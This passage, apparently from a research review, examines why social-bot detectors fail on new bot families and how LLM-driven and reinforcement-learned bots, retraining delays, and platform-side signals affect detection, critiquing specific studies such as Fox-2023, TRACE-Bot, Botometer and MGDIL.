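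Because campaigns turn over, a dataset gathered on one day is a narrow sample of the campaigns that will run over the next month, just as a dataset gathered around one hashtag is a narrow sample of that day's campaigns. In either case, the detector has to classify bot families it was not trained on. This can happen without any family improving. Some operators do change their bots to avoid detection, but the results described here can't show how much of the failure is due to that.

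### A study that could separate the causes

Cresci proposes testing detectors on different types of bots and on data collected at different times, and notes that most developers test on one type at one time. A study could cover both by repeating the same collection every six months for several years. Each time, researchers might buy followers and promotion from the same shops, run the same honeypots, and draw a new human sample by the same method. They would save every profile and post immediately, so that later suspensions could not remove the bots that are easiest to detect.

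They would then train a detector on some families from the first round and compare its recall on three sets of bots.

| Bots in the test | If narrow samples are the cause | If bots evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Other families, same date | Low | High |
| The same operators' bots, two years later | High | Low |
| Other families, two years later | Low | Low |

Most existing comparisons between datasets, including Qiao and colleagues', resemble the last row, where both explanations predict failure. Comparisons like those in the first two rows would distinguish between the explanations. For the second row, buying from the same shops matters because it gives researchers some evidence, apart from the bots' behaviour, that the operator is the same.

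The study would also need the control that Liu and colleagues used, a new detector trained on each round. If the new detectors caught the later bots easily, those bots would be different from the earlier ones but no harder to detect. If the new detectors' recall also kept falling from round to round, that would be good evidence that bots were becoming more like people.

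## Which signals survive when bots are built to avoid detection

An operator can avoid detection without improving every part of a bot. Cresci notes that detectors relying on one kind of evidence, such as text or profile data, are usually the easiest to fool. How long a signal stays useful therefore depends on how hard it is to imitate. Large language models have made convincing text very easy to produce, but they can't make an account older or supply it with real followers.

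### Text

Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, warned that detectors relying on language patterns might struggle to tell a model's text from a person's. Yang and Menczer (2023) described a real example in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, explaining how they had found 1,140 LLM-driven bots on Twitter. These bots make up the Fox-2023 collection, which Yang and Menczer call fox8-23.

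Some bots revealed themselves by tweeting ChatGPT's refusals to fulfill requests, which at the time often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. Most were probably not bots, since 76 accounts in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets and prompted visitors to install dubious software. The researchers picked out all 1,140 accounts that had linked to any of the three.

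These accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They posted stolen selfies, replied to other users and retweeted, and had an average of 74 followers. Yang and Menczer, who had both worked on Botometer, reported that its recall on these bots was close to zero. They had expected this because Botometer was trained before ChatGPT was released. They added that even experts can't easily recognise such accounts one at a time.

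Tools for spotting machine-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial service, gave a near-zero probability of machine authorship even to tweets in which a bot called itself a language model. A classifier from OpenAI looked more promising, separating the bots from an equal number of humans with an F1 of 0.84 when its scores were averaged over each account's tweets. However, the researchers had chosen the threshold that worked best on those same accounts.

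The classifier then flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious when checked by hand. Many of the wrongly flagged accounts had posted just one or two short tweets, and the classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above the threshold. These were early tools, but the models that write bots' posts have also improved since 2023.

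The search could find only operators careless enough to let refusals through, so Fox-2023 provides little evidence about careful ones. It does show that operators can't freely change the links in their tweets. Only about 3% of the bots' tweets linked to the three websites, yet those links connected the accounts. A language model can reword the text around a link in endless ways, but the link still has to lead to whatever the operator is promoting, and without it the operator would lose visitors.

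### Profiles

The best published scores on Fox-2023 come from a detector that uses several signals. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, reported an accuracy of 98.5% on this collection and 97.5% on BotSim-24, a simulated network with LLM-driven bots. Their detector combines three kinds of data:

- **Profile:** the name, description, settings, follower counts and so on.
- **Actions:** the order of an account's tweets, retweets and replies, and how far a compression program can shrink that sequence. Repetitive sequences shrink more.
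- **Tweets:** scores from two programs that estimate whether a language model wrote each tweet.

The team also removed these one or two at a time to see what each contributed.

| Data used | Fox-2023, accuracy | BotSim-24, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Tweets only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Profile and actions | 98.0% | 98.5% |
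| Actions and tweets | 92.8% | 78.3% |

A detector using only the profile did as well as the full detector on Fox-2023 and slightly better on BotSim-24. The tweet scores, which were meant to catch LLM-driven bots in particular, added almost nothing when combined with the profile.

It is surprising that profiles remain a useful signal, because a name, a photograph and a description are easy to invent. The test conditions may explain the result. Wang and colleagues split each collection at random, with 60% of the accounts for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The detector misjudged 7 of the 456 accounts in the Fox-2023 test, but it had trained on hundreds of other bots from the same botnet.

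The humans in Fox-2023 could also have made the task easier. Yang and Menczer took 285 of them from each of four older collections, whose tweets were gathered years before ChatGPT existed. Most of the bots had profile descriptions, and these commonly mentioned cryptocurrencies and blockchains. In Wang and colleagues' own example of a correctly identified bot, the display name refers to Bitcoin and the description is full of cryptocurrency hashtags. A detector could therefore do very well by separating cryptocurrency-themed accounts of 2023 from a mixture of people from several years earlier. The test would be much harder if the humans were cryptocurrency enthusiasts too.

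Profile data may be less useful for detecting newer bots. A random forest that Qiao and colleagues trained on profile data from older collections did far worse than guessing on Fox-2023.

### Account history

Some profile data is harder to fake because it builds up over time. In *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, Gaurang Katyal tested how well such data identifies bots without any text. The study used 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, 43% of which were labeled as bots by people who had checked the profiles. Katyal used a random forest with 24 features, such as posts per day since the account's creation, the ratio of accounts followed to followers, and whether the profile was complete.

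In five-fold cross-validation, this classifier had an AUC of 0.977. A second classifier, using 12 features of the description and one tweet, had an AUC of 0.830. Combining both sets of features gave 0.981, so text added very little. Of the 24 features, those that are easy to change, such as the number of digits in the account's name, mattered least. Removing all the name features lowered the AUC by 0.001, while removing the rates based on account age lowered it by 0.010.

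Katyal then altered the bots' tweets to match people's use of links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters. The text classifier's AUC on the test accounts fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the history classifier's stayed at 0.981. The history classifier's AUC couldn't have changed, because none of its 24 features depends on what a tweet says, so the test doesn't show that history is hard to fake. Katyal also didn't use a language model to alter the tweets, and doing so might lower the text classifier's AUC further.

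The humans in this collection were unusual in that Twitter had verified 46% of them, compared with only 1% of the bots. A rule that flagged every unverified account as a bot would have a recall of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.46, for a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Removing the badge and the other profile-completeness features hardly changed the classifier's AUC, so the classifier doesn't depend on the badge. But the badges suggest that many of these people were well known, and other features reflect this too. The geometric mean of follower counts, which a few celebrities distort less than an ordinary average, was about 9,800 for the humans and 175 for the bots. Well-known people are easier to distinguish from obscure bots than ordinary people are.

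An operator can fake an account's history by waiting for the account to age or by buying an old one. The average human account in Katyal's data was 6.6 years old, and the average bot account was 3.9. Most of the Fox-2023 accounts were more than seven years old, so their age would have made them look human. Yang and Menczer don't say how the operator got them.

Cresci reports follower prices as low as $12 per 1,000. At that price, raising one bot from 175 followers to 9,800 would cost about $115, or $115,000 for 1,000 bots. The followers might not last, since Twitter suspended nearly three-quarters of those Cresci's team had bought. Verification used to be very hard for a bot to get, but X has sold it since late 2022, and Katyal warns against relying on it now.

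A bought account keeps its old posts, which may not match its later activity. Katyal gives the example of an account with six quiet years of posts about a hobby, followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages. The 24 features wouldn't reveal this change, because they describe the account's totals at one moment.

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) presents a detector that compares an account's behaviour in different periods. Unusually small changes suggest automation, while large ones may mean that the account has a new purpose or that its operator is trying to avoid detection. The detector had an F1 of 0.94 on Fox-2023, but that score has the same weakness as TRACE-Bot's, because the human accounts came from older collections. People also change their habits when they get a new job or return after a long break, so a sudden change is a reason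 to check an account but doesn't prove that it is a bot.

Fox-2023, a collection of LLM-driven bots that Yang and Menczer had checked by hand, had been public for about three years when Katyal wrote that nobody had published such a collection. Running the history classifier on those accounts, with ordinary users as the human examples, would be a much harder test than altering tweets was.

### Timing and the order of actions

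Software can post at any hour and in any order, so changing these signals costs almost nothing. It can reduce the bots' influence, however, because clients such as the Rome candidate and buyers of Likes want quick results. An operator who spreads the same actions over weeks may have less to sell.

In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci and colleagues examined one such change by randomly shuffling the action string of each Rome and Amazon bot 1,000 times. The bots' shared runs became shorter, but the curves still looked very different from real users'. Most of a typical bot's actions were of one kind, and shuffling doesn't change the proportions. If one letter made up 90% of each string, two random strings of 3,200 letters would typically share a run of about 70 letters instead of 14. The team expected detection to remain fairly accurate but gave no scores for the shuffled bots.

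The Fox-2023 bots did not have this weakness because they mixed their actions fairly evenly. On average, 26% of their posts were original tweets, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes. If strings with that mixture were shuffled, they would share runs hardly longer than those shared by people whose actions were evenly mixed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an older detector that compresses digital DNA was 82% accurate on Fox-2023 but only 53% on BotSim-24, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

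*Social Fingerprinting* proposes using the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps, for bots with varied behaviour. The strings ATTTAT and ATTCTAT share an unbroken run of only three letters, because a reply (C) interrupts the second one. Their longest common subsequence has six letters, since skipping the C leaves ATTTAT. But allowing gaps also makes unrelated accounts look more alike. Two random strings with three equally common letters typically have a common subsequence about 70% as long as the strings themselves, so bots and people would be harder to tell apart.

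### Connections

Bots can easily follow each other, but doing so leaves a pattern. The Fox-2023 bots followed an average of 13 others in the botnet, and most were close to that average. In real networks, follower counts vary much more, with a few very popular accounts and many that have hardly any followers. The bots also replied to each other unusually often. Within the botnet, 0.2% of pairs had a reply between them, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted ChatGPT's phrase. Yang and Menczer chose that comparison group because its members shared an interest in AI, so a common interest alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

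Bots need more effort to get connections with real people. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that most of the graph detectors they tried were less accurate on a new simulated network of language-model agents than on earlier simulations. But a simulation can't show how many real people would follow such bots back, or how much work it would take to persuade them.

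Graph detectors also vary widely in accuracy. On BotSim-24, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies between 57% and 69% for three versions of BotRGCN, but 97% for CACL, another graph detector. Both kinds had trained on part of the same simulated network. One graph detector's low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network contains no evidence of bots, though CACL's high accuracy may come partly from account data as well as connections.

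### Similarity within a group

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) simulated bots designed to behave, as a group, like a group of people. This resemblance let them escape three detectors. The simulation measured how closely the bots resembled people, but not how well they would promote anything.

Bots that act less alike usually coordinate less. Suppose 1,000 bots only retweet one candidate, and each picks which of the candidate's messages to retweet at random. If each bot retweets a share q of the messages, quickly enough for SynchroTrap to count any shared retweet as a match, the similarity of two bots will be about q / (2 − q), which falls as q falls.

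| Share of messages each bot retweets | Retweets per message | Similarity of two bots |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 250 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.05 |

At 25%, two bots are no more alike than the two established activists in the earlier example, but the candidate gets only a quarter of the retweets. Making up the difference would take 4,000 accounts instead of 1,000, and each extra account costs money and adds to the risk of discovery. The detector therefore limits what the bots can do even when they evade it this way.

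Bots can vary their wording without losing reach. Some detectors look for many accounts that push the same content into a trending topic at the same time. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that language models now make such surface signals easy to avoid, since each account can phrase the message differently or in another language. Comparing the meaning of posts might recover some of the lost evidence, but *TeleTwin* leaves open how much. Real supporters of a cause also make the same points in different words, so similar meaning is probably weaker evidence than identical text.

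Operators also need real people to share their posts. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) examines which strategies survive when an operator seeks engagement while evading a detector that keeps learning. Most tests leave out this combination. The paper also suggests that an operator may need little disguise. Detectors that used text, the spread of posts or both had average F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92 on operators in their training data, but between 0.52 and 0.55 on a different operator.

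### Bots that learn from a detector

La Gatta and colleagues studied bots that had learned to balance influence against the risk of detection. The experiment took place on DartPost, a social network built for research, with 225 paid participants in the United States and 80 bots. The bots belonged to four campaigns, which promoted a wealth tax, a Medicare policy, genetically modified food and a favourable view of the US government's response to Covid-19.

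The bots had trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts to rewards and penalties. They earned rewards for winning human followers and making other accounts' views of the topic more favourable, and penalties when a detector suspended them. The detector, a random forest that used behaviour such as posting frequency and follower growth, regularly scanned all the accounts during the five-day experiment. Each campaign started with five active bots and had 15 in reserve to replace any it lost.

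Participants could report suspected bots every day. La Gatta and colleagues pooled these reports and compared them with untuned language models and with detectors trained on TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 or caverlee-2011. They later trained the same detectors on part of the experiment's data and tested them on the rest. The table gives each method's accuracy, with a range where the team tried three training datasets.

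| Judge | Before training on DartPost | After training on DartPost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled human reports | 0.645 | – |
| BotBuster | 0.43 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Random forest | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.62 |

Before they were trained on DartPost, the detectors performed close to chance. One version of the random forest labeled every account a bot. Its precision was 0.513, which means about half of the accounts it scored were bots, far more than the 26% among all 305 accounts. If the scored accounts included all 80 bots, they included only 76 humans.

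The paper describes the human reports as covering all 305 accounts, but the published scores seem to come from a smaller set of the 80 bots and the 86 participants, out of 225, who used the network actively (32 of them every day). On that set, the pooled reports caught 41 bots and wrongly flagged 20 humans. If only 15% of accounts were bots, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of 0.28.

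The pooling method also gave the humans some help, because La Gatta and colleagues weighted each report by the F1 of the person who made it, which they could calculate only because they knew which accounts were bots. A platform might estimate such weights by checking users' past reports. When they instead flagged every account with at least one report, accuracy was 0.584, barely better than the best BotBuster result of 0.558. With so few accounts, even the gap between 0.645 and 0.558 could be due to chance.

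Several reports were better evidence that an account was a bot than one report. Of the 30 accounts with one report, 14 were bots, compared with six of the seven with four reports. But 38 of the 80 bots received no reports, and the participants didn't get better at finding bots over the five days.

The bots' training may not explain the detectors' poor scores. The experiment had no simple bots for comparison, and the detectors were trained on Twitter data. Accounts on DartPost were only days old and began with an average of three to six connections each, so features such as account age and follower count could have caused these detectors to misclassify them however the bots behaved.

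The scores after retraining suggest that the bots could still be told apart from humans. The random forest improved the most and became the most accurate single detector, even though the bots had learned to avoid that kind of detector. Combining the detectors raised accuracy to 0.78, and adding the human reports raised it to 0.80. All these scores are for known bots, because the training and test accounts came from the same four campaigns. The experiment had also ended before the retraining, so the bots could not adapt to the retrained detectors.

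## Whether detectors can be updated fast enough

Optimists see detectors' failures on new bots as temporary. A detector misses a new family until someone labels a few of its members, and then it catches most of the rest. For some of the families Echeverría's team tested, eight labelled bots were enough. Ferrara quotes Botometer's developers as saying it has been "routinely upgraded to stay accurate and relevant".

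A simple model shows what a delay costs. Suppose new families appear at a steady rate, each stays active for L months, and the detector's owners add labelled examples D months after a family starts. If D is less than L, the share of active bots from families missing from the training data is

u = D / L

The table shows the overall recall this gives under the earlier formula, assuming that families last 12 months and recall on known families is 0.90.

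| Delay before labels arrive | Overall recall if recall on new families is 0.10 | Overall recall if it is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 9 months | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 12 months or more | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Detector owners can therefore get labels sooner or improve recall on bot families that nobody has labelled yet. Recall on new families hardly matters if labels arrive after one month, but it matters a great deal if they take nine.

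### From 21% to 92%

Botometer's results on the Rome candidate's bots seem to support the view that detectors can be updated fast enough. It caught 21% of them in the 2017 test and 92% when Echeverría and colleagues checked the 551 still available.

The developers' list of versions, which Yang and colleagues published in 2019, helps explain the change.

| Version | In use from | Features | Training data |
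|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 1,150 | caverlee-2011 |
| 2 | May 2016 | 1,150 | The above, plus a hand-labelled sample of accounts with high and low Botometer scores |
| 3 | May 2018 | 1,209 | The above, plus cresci-2017, pronbots, bought followers, celebrities and accounts that users had given feedback on |

The Rome bots are part of cresci-2017, so they entered Botometer's training data with version 3. Echeverría's team give no date for their check, but they posted their paper in September 2018, four months after version 3 went live. Their other scores also suggest that they used version 3, because Botometer generally caught a larger share of the bots in cresci-2017 than of other bots. It flagged at least 92% of the accounts in every cresci-2017 group except one of job-offer spammers, where it flagged 66%. Among the nine scored groups from outside cresci-2017, it flagged less than 30%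 of the accounts in seven and at most 83% in the other two.

The 92% was therefore probably measured on the same accounts that Botometer had trained on. It shows that retraining can help a detector catch bots it used to miss, but not that version 3 would have caught a similar family absent from its training data. The new training data may not explain the whole rise, since version 3 also had new features and rescaled scores.

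Cresci's team date the campaign to 2014, so its bots entered the training data about four years later.

### Adding data and leaving some out

Adding collections could also help detectors catch bots that are still missing from the training data. Yang and colleagues tested this by training a series of models on more and more collections, all with version 3's features. They scored each model by cross-validation and on collections it had not trained on.

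As the training data grew, the models could learn new types of bots while still detecting the old ones accurately. They were generally less accurate on a collection left out of training than on the same collection once it was included. They classified unfamiliar humans more accurately than unfamiliar bots, and did better on unfamiliar bots that resembled some in the training data, as spambots did. The largest gain came from adding pronbots, which have few tweets and realistic profiles. Adding data mostly improved detection of the kinds of bots that were added.

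Much of the same team then found that more training data can also make detectors worse. In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019), Yang, Varol and colleagues trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another. Some pairs of datasets gave an AUC below 0.5, which means the classifiers tended to score the humans in the test set as more bot-like than the bots.

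The researchers therefore tried every combination of eight collections that included both bots and humans, which was 247 of the 255 possible. They trained a random forest on each combination, using 20 features from the profile, and ranked the 247 models on six tests. One test was cross-validation, four used collections kept out of training, and one measured agreement with Botometer on 100,000 random accounts. They multiplied each model's six ranks together and chose the model with the lowest product.

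The winning model was trained on five of the eight collections, leaving out caverlee-2011, the pronbots and a set of bought followers. The table compares its AUC with those of Botometer and a model trained on all eight.

| Test | Botometer | Five chosen collections | All eight collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Self-declared bots and verified users | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
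| midterm-2018 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| gilani-2017 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Leaving out three collections improved every score, but among the four held-out collections, scores on the two hardest improved least. The chosen model's AUC averaged 0.82 over these four, the same as Botometer's, which is a good result for a detector that uses 20 features instead of more than 1,000.

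Even these held-out scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the four collections to choose the model. The best of 247 models will owe part of its lead to luck, and only a fifth, unseen collection could show how much. Choosing the model with the lowest product of ranks also doesn't guarantee that it does well on every test. A model ranked first on five tests and 200th on the sixth has a product of 200, so it beats a model ranked third on all six, whose product is 729.

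The detector's threshold may also need updating. In cross-validation, the model's best F1 was 0.94, at a threshold of 0.48. On the held-out collections, its best F1 was 0.77, with a recall of 0.68, at a threshold of 0.32. Someone facing new bots would need labelled examples of them to know that the threshold should be lower.

### One classifier for each type of bot

A single random forest has to fit one set of rules to very different bots. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020), the most useful feature for detecting traditional spambots was how much their use of adjectives varied. For social spambots it was a measure of sentiment, and for fake followers the ratio of accounts followed to followers.

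The team therefore trained a separate forest for each type of bot, using that type and an equal number of humans. They kept the old Botometer forest, trained on everything, as a specialist in recognising humans. If s₀ is the general forest's bot score and s₁ to sₙ are the specialists' scores, the system compares

1 − s₀, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

and uses the score of whichever forest has the highest value. Suppose the general forest gives an account 0.30, the fake-follower forest gives it 0.85, and the others give it less than 0.30. The largest of the compared values is 0.85, so the account gets a bot score of 0.85 and the label "fake follower". If the fake-follower forest had given it only 0.60, the general forest's 0.70 would have won, and the bot score would have been 0.30.

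This became version 4 of Botometer, which raised average recall on six test collections from 42% to 84%, precision from 52% to 64% and F1 from 47% to 73%. The gains were smaller when the team combined the collections and removed duplicates. Recall rose from 77% to 86% and F1 from 73% to 77%, while precision stayed at 70%.

The average across the six collections looks better partly because it gives small and large collections equal weight, and one has only 27 bots. Another consists of bots and humans that also appear in two of the others. Two collections also contain self-declared bots from the training data, though the new version still beat the old one on both when the team removed those bots from training. The combined test also has a weakness, because about three-quarters of its bots come from one collection about stocks.

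The new version caught more bots partly by flagging more accounts. The combined test had 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans, so its 86% recall and 70% precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 39% of the humans, up from about 35% for the old version. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.71 to about 0.73. If only 15% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision of 28%.

Specialists have a clearer advantage in speed. To learn a new type, the old version had to retrain on more than 67,000 accounts, so 50 new examples would have little effect. The new version can train an extra forest on the new examples without retraining the existing ones. When the researchers added examples from a held-out collection 50 at a time, the new version's F1 rose faster than the old version's. However, someone still has to notice a new type, and the isolated clusters of spambots that Hays's team found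 suggest that specialists could miss bots that fall between types.

### Learning from unlabelled accounts

Labels are scarce, but unlabelled accounts are not. Self-supervised training uses them to learn a general description of accounts before any labels come in. Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2024), in *BotSSCL*, made an altered copy of each account by replacing 60% of its features with values from other accounts. They trained a neural network to give the original and its copy similar vectors, and different accounts different ones. For an account with vector z and a copy with vector z⁺, the loss is

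−log [exp(sim(z, z⁺) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ) / τ)]

Here sim measures similarity, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity, and the sum covers the copy and the other accounts in the batch. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the copy's similarity is 0.9. If three other accounts have similarities of 0.1, the loss is 0.47. If theirs were 0.8, the loss would be 1.24, and training would reduce their similarity. A simple classifier then learns from labelled accounts which vectors belong to bots.

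With the same settings throughout, F1 was 77% and 79% when the training and test accounts came from the same collection. It fell to about 67% when the team trained on either collection and tested on the other. These scores appear to be averages for bots and humans, so guessing would give about 50%, and the method kept more than half of its lead over guessing. However, both collections contain hand-labelled accounts from the same period, so this test is easier than detecting a new generation of bots.

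An earlier self-supervised detector, *SATAR*, was designed to adapt to evolving bots by training on many unlabelled users. In Akhtar's tests, its F1 was only 40% on one collection and 58% on the other, even when it was trained and tested on the same collection. These results come from a competitor, and SATAR may do better with other settings.

### MGDIL: hiding where an account came from

The best recent held-out scores come from MGDIL (Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning), the detector that Qiao and colleagues trained on 13 older collections and tested on TwiBot-20 and Fox-2023. It addresses the dataset quirks in two stages.

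The first stage puts every account's data into the same format. A program writes the profile as text, with "unknown" for missing fields. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then summarises the account's posts under five headings: themes, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. The summaries worked better than the raw posts, perhaps because they leave out a lot of irrelevant detail.

In the second stage, a much smaller language model turns this text into a vector, and training minimises a combined loss:

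L = L_cls + 0.2 L_adv + 0.2 L_con

L_cls penalises wrong verdicts about bots and humans. L_con draws together accounts of the same class from different collections and separates bots from humans.

L_adv is the loss of a second classifier, which predicts from an account's vector which collection the account came from. For each account, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right collection. Training improves the classifier's predictions while changing the vectors to make prediction harder. If the classifier gives the right collection a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it can do no better than chance among 13 equally large collections, the loss is 2.56, and the vectors no longer reveal the source. A clue such as the word "earthquake" in cresci-2017 should then lose its influence.

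Removing information about which collection an account came from can conflict with detecting bots. Six of the 13 collections contain only bots or only humans, so for those accounts, knowing the collection is enough to tell whether the account is a bot. A vector with no information about the collection would therefore also lose some evidence about whether the account is a bot. This may be one reason the method did best when the extra losses had small weights.

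| Detector | TwiBot-20, accuracy | TwiBot-20, macro-F1 | Fox-2023, accuracy | Fox-2023, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, profile only | 71.3% | 0.70 | 54.5% | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa, posts only | 52.7% | 0.49 | 89.4% | 0.80 |
| RGT, a graph detector, with adaptive tuning | 67.7% | 0.67 | – | – |
| AdaBot | 64.4% | 0.74 (as printed) | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompt only | 57.4% | 0.39 | 80.0% | 0.57 |
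| Tuned language model, without L_adv and L_con | 77.4% | 0.73 | – | 0.70 |
| MGDIL | 79.8% | 0.77 | 96.4% | 0.94 |

AdaBot and adaptive tuning are both designed to handle differences between training and test accounts. AdaBot's reported macro-F1 is higher than its accuracy, which is impossible with only two classes, so one of those figures must be wrong.

MGDIL had the highest accuracy on both collections. Its two scores on Fox-2023 imply that about four-fifths of the test accounts belonged to one class. A program that always chose that class would be about 80% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44, so MGDIL's macro-F1 of 0.94 is impressive.

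All the bots in Fox-2023 come from one botnet. In Echeverría's tests, recall on unseen bot families ranged from below 1% to 98%, so success on one family is weak evidence of success on another. The human accounts in Fox-2023 came from four older collections, and if any of those were among the 13 used to train MGDIL, its training data may have included some of the same accounts. MGDIL's language models are also newer than both test collections, so they may have been trained on later information about such bots.

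On TwiBot-20, a broader test, MGDIL's accuracy was slightly below the 82% that Hays's team got by checking only whether Twitter had verified the account. Their rule had the advantage of being trained on TwiBot-20 itself, but MGDIL might have learned the same rule from other data, because one of its training collections consists entirely of verified users labelled human. Repeating the test without the verification badge would show how much MGDIL depends on it.

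It is also unclear how much the extra losses contributed. When Qiao's team removed both from MGDIL, accuracy fell only to 77.1% on TwiBot-20 and 93.7% on Fox-2023. That version had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on Fox-2023. The tuned language model in the table also lacked both losses, but its macro-F1 averaged 0.70 and varied widely between runs. The gap between these two similar models is larger than the gain from the losses.

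Profile data still mattered a lot. When the researchers hid a random 60% of the available profile fields, macro-F1 fell to 0.50 on TwiBot-20 and 0.56 on Fox-2023. The summaries of posts did not make up for the missing fields.

### Late labels and narrower access

Retraining a detector requires labeled examples of new bots, which often become available only after the bots have done harm. The "Bursty" bots tweeted their links soon after creation and then stopped tweeting, so even a detector retrained within a week might have found only abandoned accounts. Those examples could still help detect the next campaign, but only if its operators use similar methods.

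Old labels also go out of date. When Akhtar and colleagues downloaded two collections in March 2023, only 2,074 of the 2,573 accounts in one were usable, and 2,315 of the 2,652 in the other. Accounts that survive can change owner or purpose. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues checked 50 accounts labelled human that their new detector rated as likely bots. The label no longer fit most of them, because they had been inactive for years, had turned to spam or were controlled by other software.

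Fresh accounts have become harder to collect. According to Yang and colleagues, Twitter's old limits let Botometer check 43,200 accounts a day with one access key, while a profile-only detector could check 8.6 million. Twitter ended free access to its data service in 2023. Akhtar's team cite the new limits as a drawback of detectors that need to know who follows whom. The newest real bots in MGDIL's test date from 2023, more than three years ago.

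Platforms can also withdraw particular kinds of data. For version 3, Botometer's developers added features to detect mismatched time zones, such as an account that claims to be on the US east coast but has followers mostly on Moscow time. Twitter then stopped supplying time zones and some language data, so the developers removed the features that used them, leaving 1,160 of the 1,209 features.

A public detector is also weak because bot operators can use it. Under the old limits, an operator with one access key and 1,000 bots could have checked each bot 43 times a day and changed it until it passed. Version 4 shows a separate score for each type of bot, which helps honest users understand a verdict but also shows an operator what to change. Frequent retraining may not be enough against an opponent who adapts. *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework* (Kong, Zhang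 and colleagues, 2025) found that a detector's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.55 against an adapting bot, even though the detector was retrained in every round.

### What platforms can see

These objections apply mainly to outsiders. A platform can see which device and network address an account uses, how it signed up, and which other accounts did the same. Operators can't look up these records or test their bots against them in private. A platform can also ask a suspicious account to confirm a phone number and use the response to label the account within minutes.

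Facebook's SynchroTrap used such records to find more than two million accounts in one month without any labelled bots. A new bot family is no harder for this kind of system to find than a known one, as long as its accounts share addresses or targets.

Speed matters even more at sign-up. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2025, about 12 million a day, and caught many within minutes of their creation. Accounts that new have hardly any posts or followers, so the evidence must come mostly from the sign-up itself, and no outside detector has access to it.

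Private signals have limits too. Ferrara notes that operators route bots through residential proxies, which make their traffic seem to come from ordinary homes. Meta estimates that some fake accounts still get through on Facebook, and in autumn 2025 researchers could buy fake engagement on seven platforms. Platforms can shorten the delay far more than outsiders can, but the public has to rely mostly on the platforms' figures to judge how well they do so.

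### Verifying people instead

Some proposals would have people prove that they are human, so that nobody needs to recognise bots. A trusted body, such as a government office, would check each person once and issue a digital credential. A social network could then allow one or a few accounts per credential, and could use cryptography to check the credential without learning who holds it. This would work equally well against old and new bot families, because an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need credentials from hundreds of people. However, people can sell or lend their credentials, and malware can act through a verified person's account, as the malicious browser extensions that CopyCatch exposed on Facebook did. Requiring credentials could also shut out people who lack identity documents or don't trust the promise of anonymity. A California law in force since July 2019 instead requires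 bots to identify themselves in certain cases, but Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues point out that it isn't guaranteed to work against malicious bots.
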